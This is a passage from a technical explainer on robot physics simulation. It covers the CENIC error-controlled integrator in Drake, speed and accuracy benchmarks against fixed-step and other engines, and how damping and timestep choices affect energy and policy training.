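2. It goes back and covers the same time in two steps of h/2.
3. It compares the final positions. The largest difference, after scaling, is the error estimate e.
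4. If e is no larger than the accuracy ε that the user requested, it keeps the result of the two half-steps. Otherwise it rejects the step.
5. It then aims for a new step of 0.9h√(ε/e), but leaves h alone if the change would be small.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and a 10-millisecond trial step produces an error of 0.004. The integrator rejects the step and retries with 4.5 milliseconds. If the error had been only 0.00001, the formula would give 90 milliseconds, but each step can be at most five times the previous one, so the next would be 50 milliseconds.

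Kurtz and Castro leave velocity out when comparing the two solutions for a step, because velocity jumps at every impact and would force very short steps. This made their method about ten times faster with many contacts, but it also means that the tolerance does not limit the energy error. Two solutions that differ by 0.5 metres per second after a 2-millisecond step differ in position by about 1 millimetre, which passes at an accuracy of 0.001. For a 1-kilogram body moving at 1 metre per second, that difference in speed could be an energy error of 0.6 joules.

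#### Accuracy and speed

The most demanding test replays a real task in which a two-armed robot drops kitchen objects into a bin and empties it onto a wire dish rack. If the time steps are too long, the thin wires, heavy arms and stiff controllers make objects rattle or pass through each other. In the table, 100 per cent means the simulation runs in real time.

| Method | Setting | Speed | Visible faults |
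|---|---|---|---|
| Error control | accuracy 0.1 | 218% | yes |
| Error control | accuracy 0.01 | 463% | yes |
| Error control | accuracy 0.001 | 342% | no |
| Error control | accuracy 0.0001 | 132% | no |
| Fixed step | 20 ms | 102% | yes |
| Fixed step | 10 ms | 180% | yes |
| Fixed step | 2 ms | 43% | yes |
| Fixed step | 1 ms | 21% | no |

The fastest clean run with error control was 16 times faster than the clean run with fixed steps. Loosening the accuracy from 0.01 to 0.1 slowed the simulation, so a looser setting does not always save time. Kurtz and Castro judged the faults by eye and did not measure energy in this test.

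In a simpler scene, fixed steps were faster. Computing ten simulated seconds of twenty hard objects falling into a box took 0.26 seconds with fixed 10-millisecond steps and 0.61 seconds with error control at 0.001. The error-controlled run used about half as many steps, but each one requires three solves. Drake's *CenicIntegrator&lt; T &gt; Class Template Reference* describes the method as often, but not always, faster than fixed steps.

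In a separate test of energy error, Kurtz and Castro simulated a 0.1-kilogram ball dropped from 1 metre onto a springy floor without dissipation, where it should bounce forever. Over 11 bounces, the energy error of the standard first-order method was proportional to the timestep. The error of a second-order version was proportional to the square of the timestep, but that version was 5 to 20 times slower on the falling objects because it was less stable. They chose the first-order method, arguing that robot simulation rarely needs strict energy conservation. That is reasonable for moving dishes but less convincing for training a robot to run or jump, where the reward can depend directly on a few joules.

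#### Limits for training and auditing

CENIC treats most stabilising controllers implicitly, so even very high gains need not shorten the step. Users can turn this off in Drake to save computation, but the error estimate can then miss instability caused by the controller. The estimate compares one full step with two half-steps, and both half-steps hold the torque from the start of the full step. With the unstable damper from earlier, where a single 5-millisecond step turns 1 rad/s into −1.5 rad/s, the two half-steps would also end at −1.5 rad/s, so comparing the velocities would show no error. According to Drake's documentation, error control alone does not protect against steps that are too long for a stiff controller. The estimate also leaves out the continuous state of other parts of the program, such as the integral term of a custom controller.

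By default, the contact forces that Drake reports come from a different model than the one that moved the robot, so an energy audit requires switching to the forces CENIC applied. Under error control, these cover only the second half of each step, so energy is easier to account for in fixed-step mode.

The published results all used a single processor thread. Training usually runs thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor, where one robot in a difficult collision could delay the rest while it takes short steps. Kurtz and Castro leave policy learning to future work, so it is unclear whether the speed advantage would hold in training.

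### What engine comparisons have measured

Erez, Tassa and Todorov, who had developed MuJoCo, published the best-known early comparison in 2015, in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. They ran the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. MuJoCo did best on the robot tests and the game engines did best on game-like scenes, so they concluded that each engine performs best on the systems it was designed for. The engines have changed so much since then that the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

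Kurtz and Castro work on Drake, and their 2025 speed test has a similar limitation. They simulated dropping three 200-kilogram rabbit-shaped objects and an unpowered Spot robot in CENIC, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Drake's existing solver. CENIC's speed was comparable to the others'. But the test ran a single scene, which disadvantages engines built for parallel simulation, and it used each engine's default settings apart from the timestep.

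Those defaults affect the result. With a 1-millisecond timestep, MuJoCo needed 7,613 solver iterations for the Spot test, and the robot sank up to 3.1 centimetres into the ground. CENIC with fixed steps needed 9,056 iterations, and the robot sank 6.4 millimetres. Because MuJoCo used fewer iterations but simulated a softer floor, these counts don't show which engine would be faster at equal accuracy. Energy comparisons such as *GAUGE* and *Kamino*, described earlier, measured drift in swinging mechanisms, not in walking robots.

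### Damping, accuracy and speed

The simplest way to prevent launches is to use implicit springs and dampers with a fairly long timestep. MuJoCo's discrete integrator and PhysX's joint drives both work this way, and both have strong algebraic support, at least for linear springs.

Such methods also remove real energy. Suppose a robot bounces on springy legs at about 3 cycles per second (ω = 20 rad/s). With an implicit spring and a 5-millisecond timestep, the energy of the bounce halves in 0.35 seconds even if the legs have no friction. At 1 millisecond, it halves in 1.7 seconds. A policy trained at the longer timestep has to use the robot's motors to replace this energy, and may never learn a gait that relies on elastic rebound.

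Implicit damping can also hide a fault in the real controller. In the repaired leg, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.00675 kg m² and kd is 2. If the robot's motor controller updated its torque only every 10 milliseconds, the highest stable kd would be 2 × 0.00675/0.01 = 1.35, so the real leg would shake even though the joint stayed steady in the repaired simulation. The earlier test would reveal the problem because it holds each torque for as long as the hardware does.

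Catto and Macklin et al. favour many short substeps, mainly because of their tests with chains and stacks. Short steps also reduce nearly every error at once, so the user doesn't have to know which force caused each one. But if a robot needs 1-millisecond steps instead of 5-millisecond ones, training has to simulate five times as many steps, and a run that took a day can take five days.

Howell and colleagues prioritize conserving energy and momentum, and their evidence is clearest for free motion. Kurtz and Castro prefer specifying an accuracy to specifying a timestep, and their dish-rack test supports this for long manipulation simulations.

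A team can train a policy with fast, well-damped settings, then test the finished policy at a smaller timestep to find out whether it depends on those settings. If the tests make up 1 per cent of all simulated time, running them at a quarter of the training timestep adds only about 3 per cent to the physics computation.
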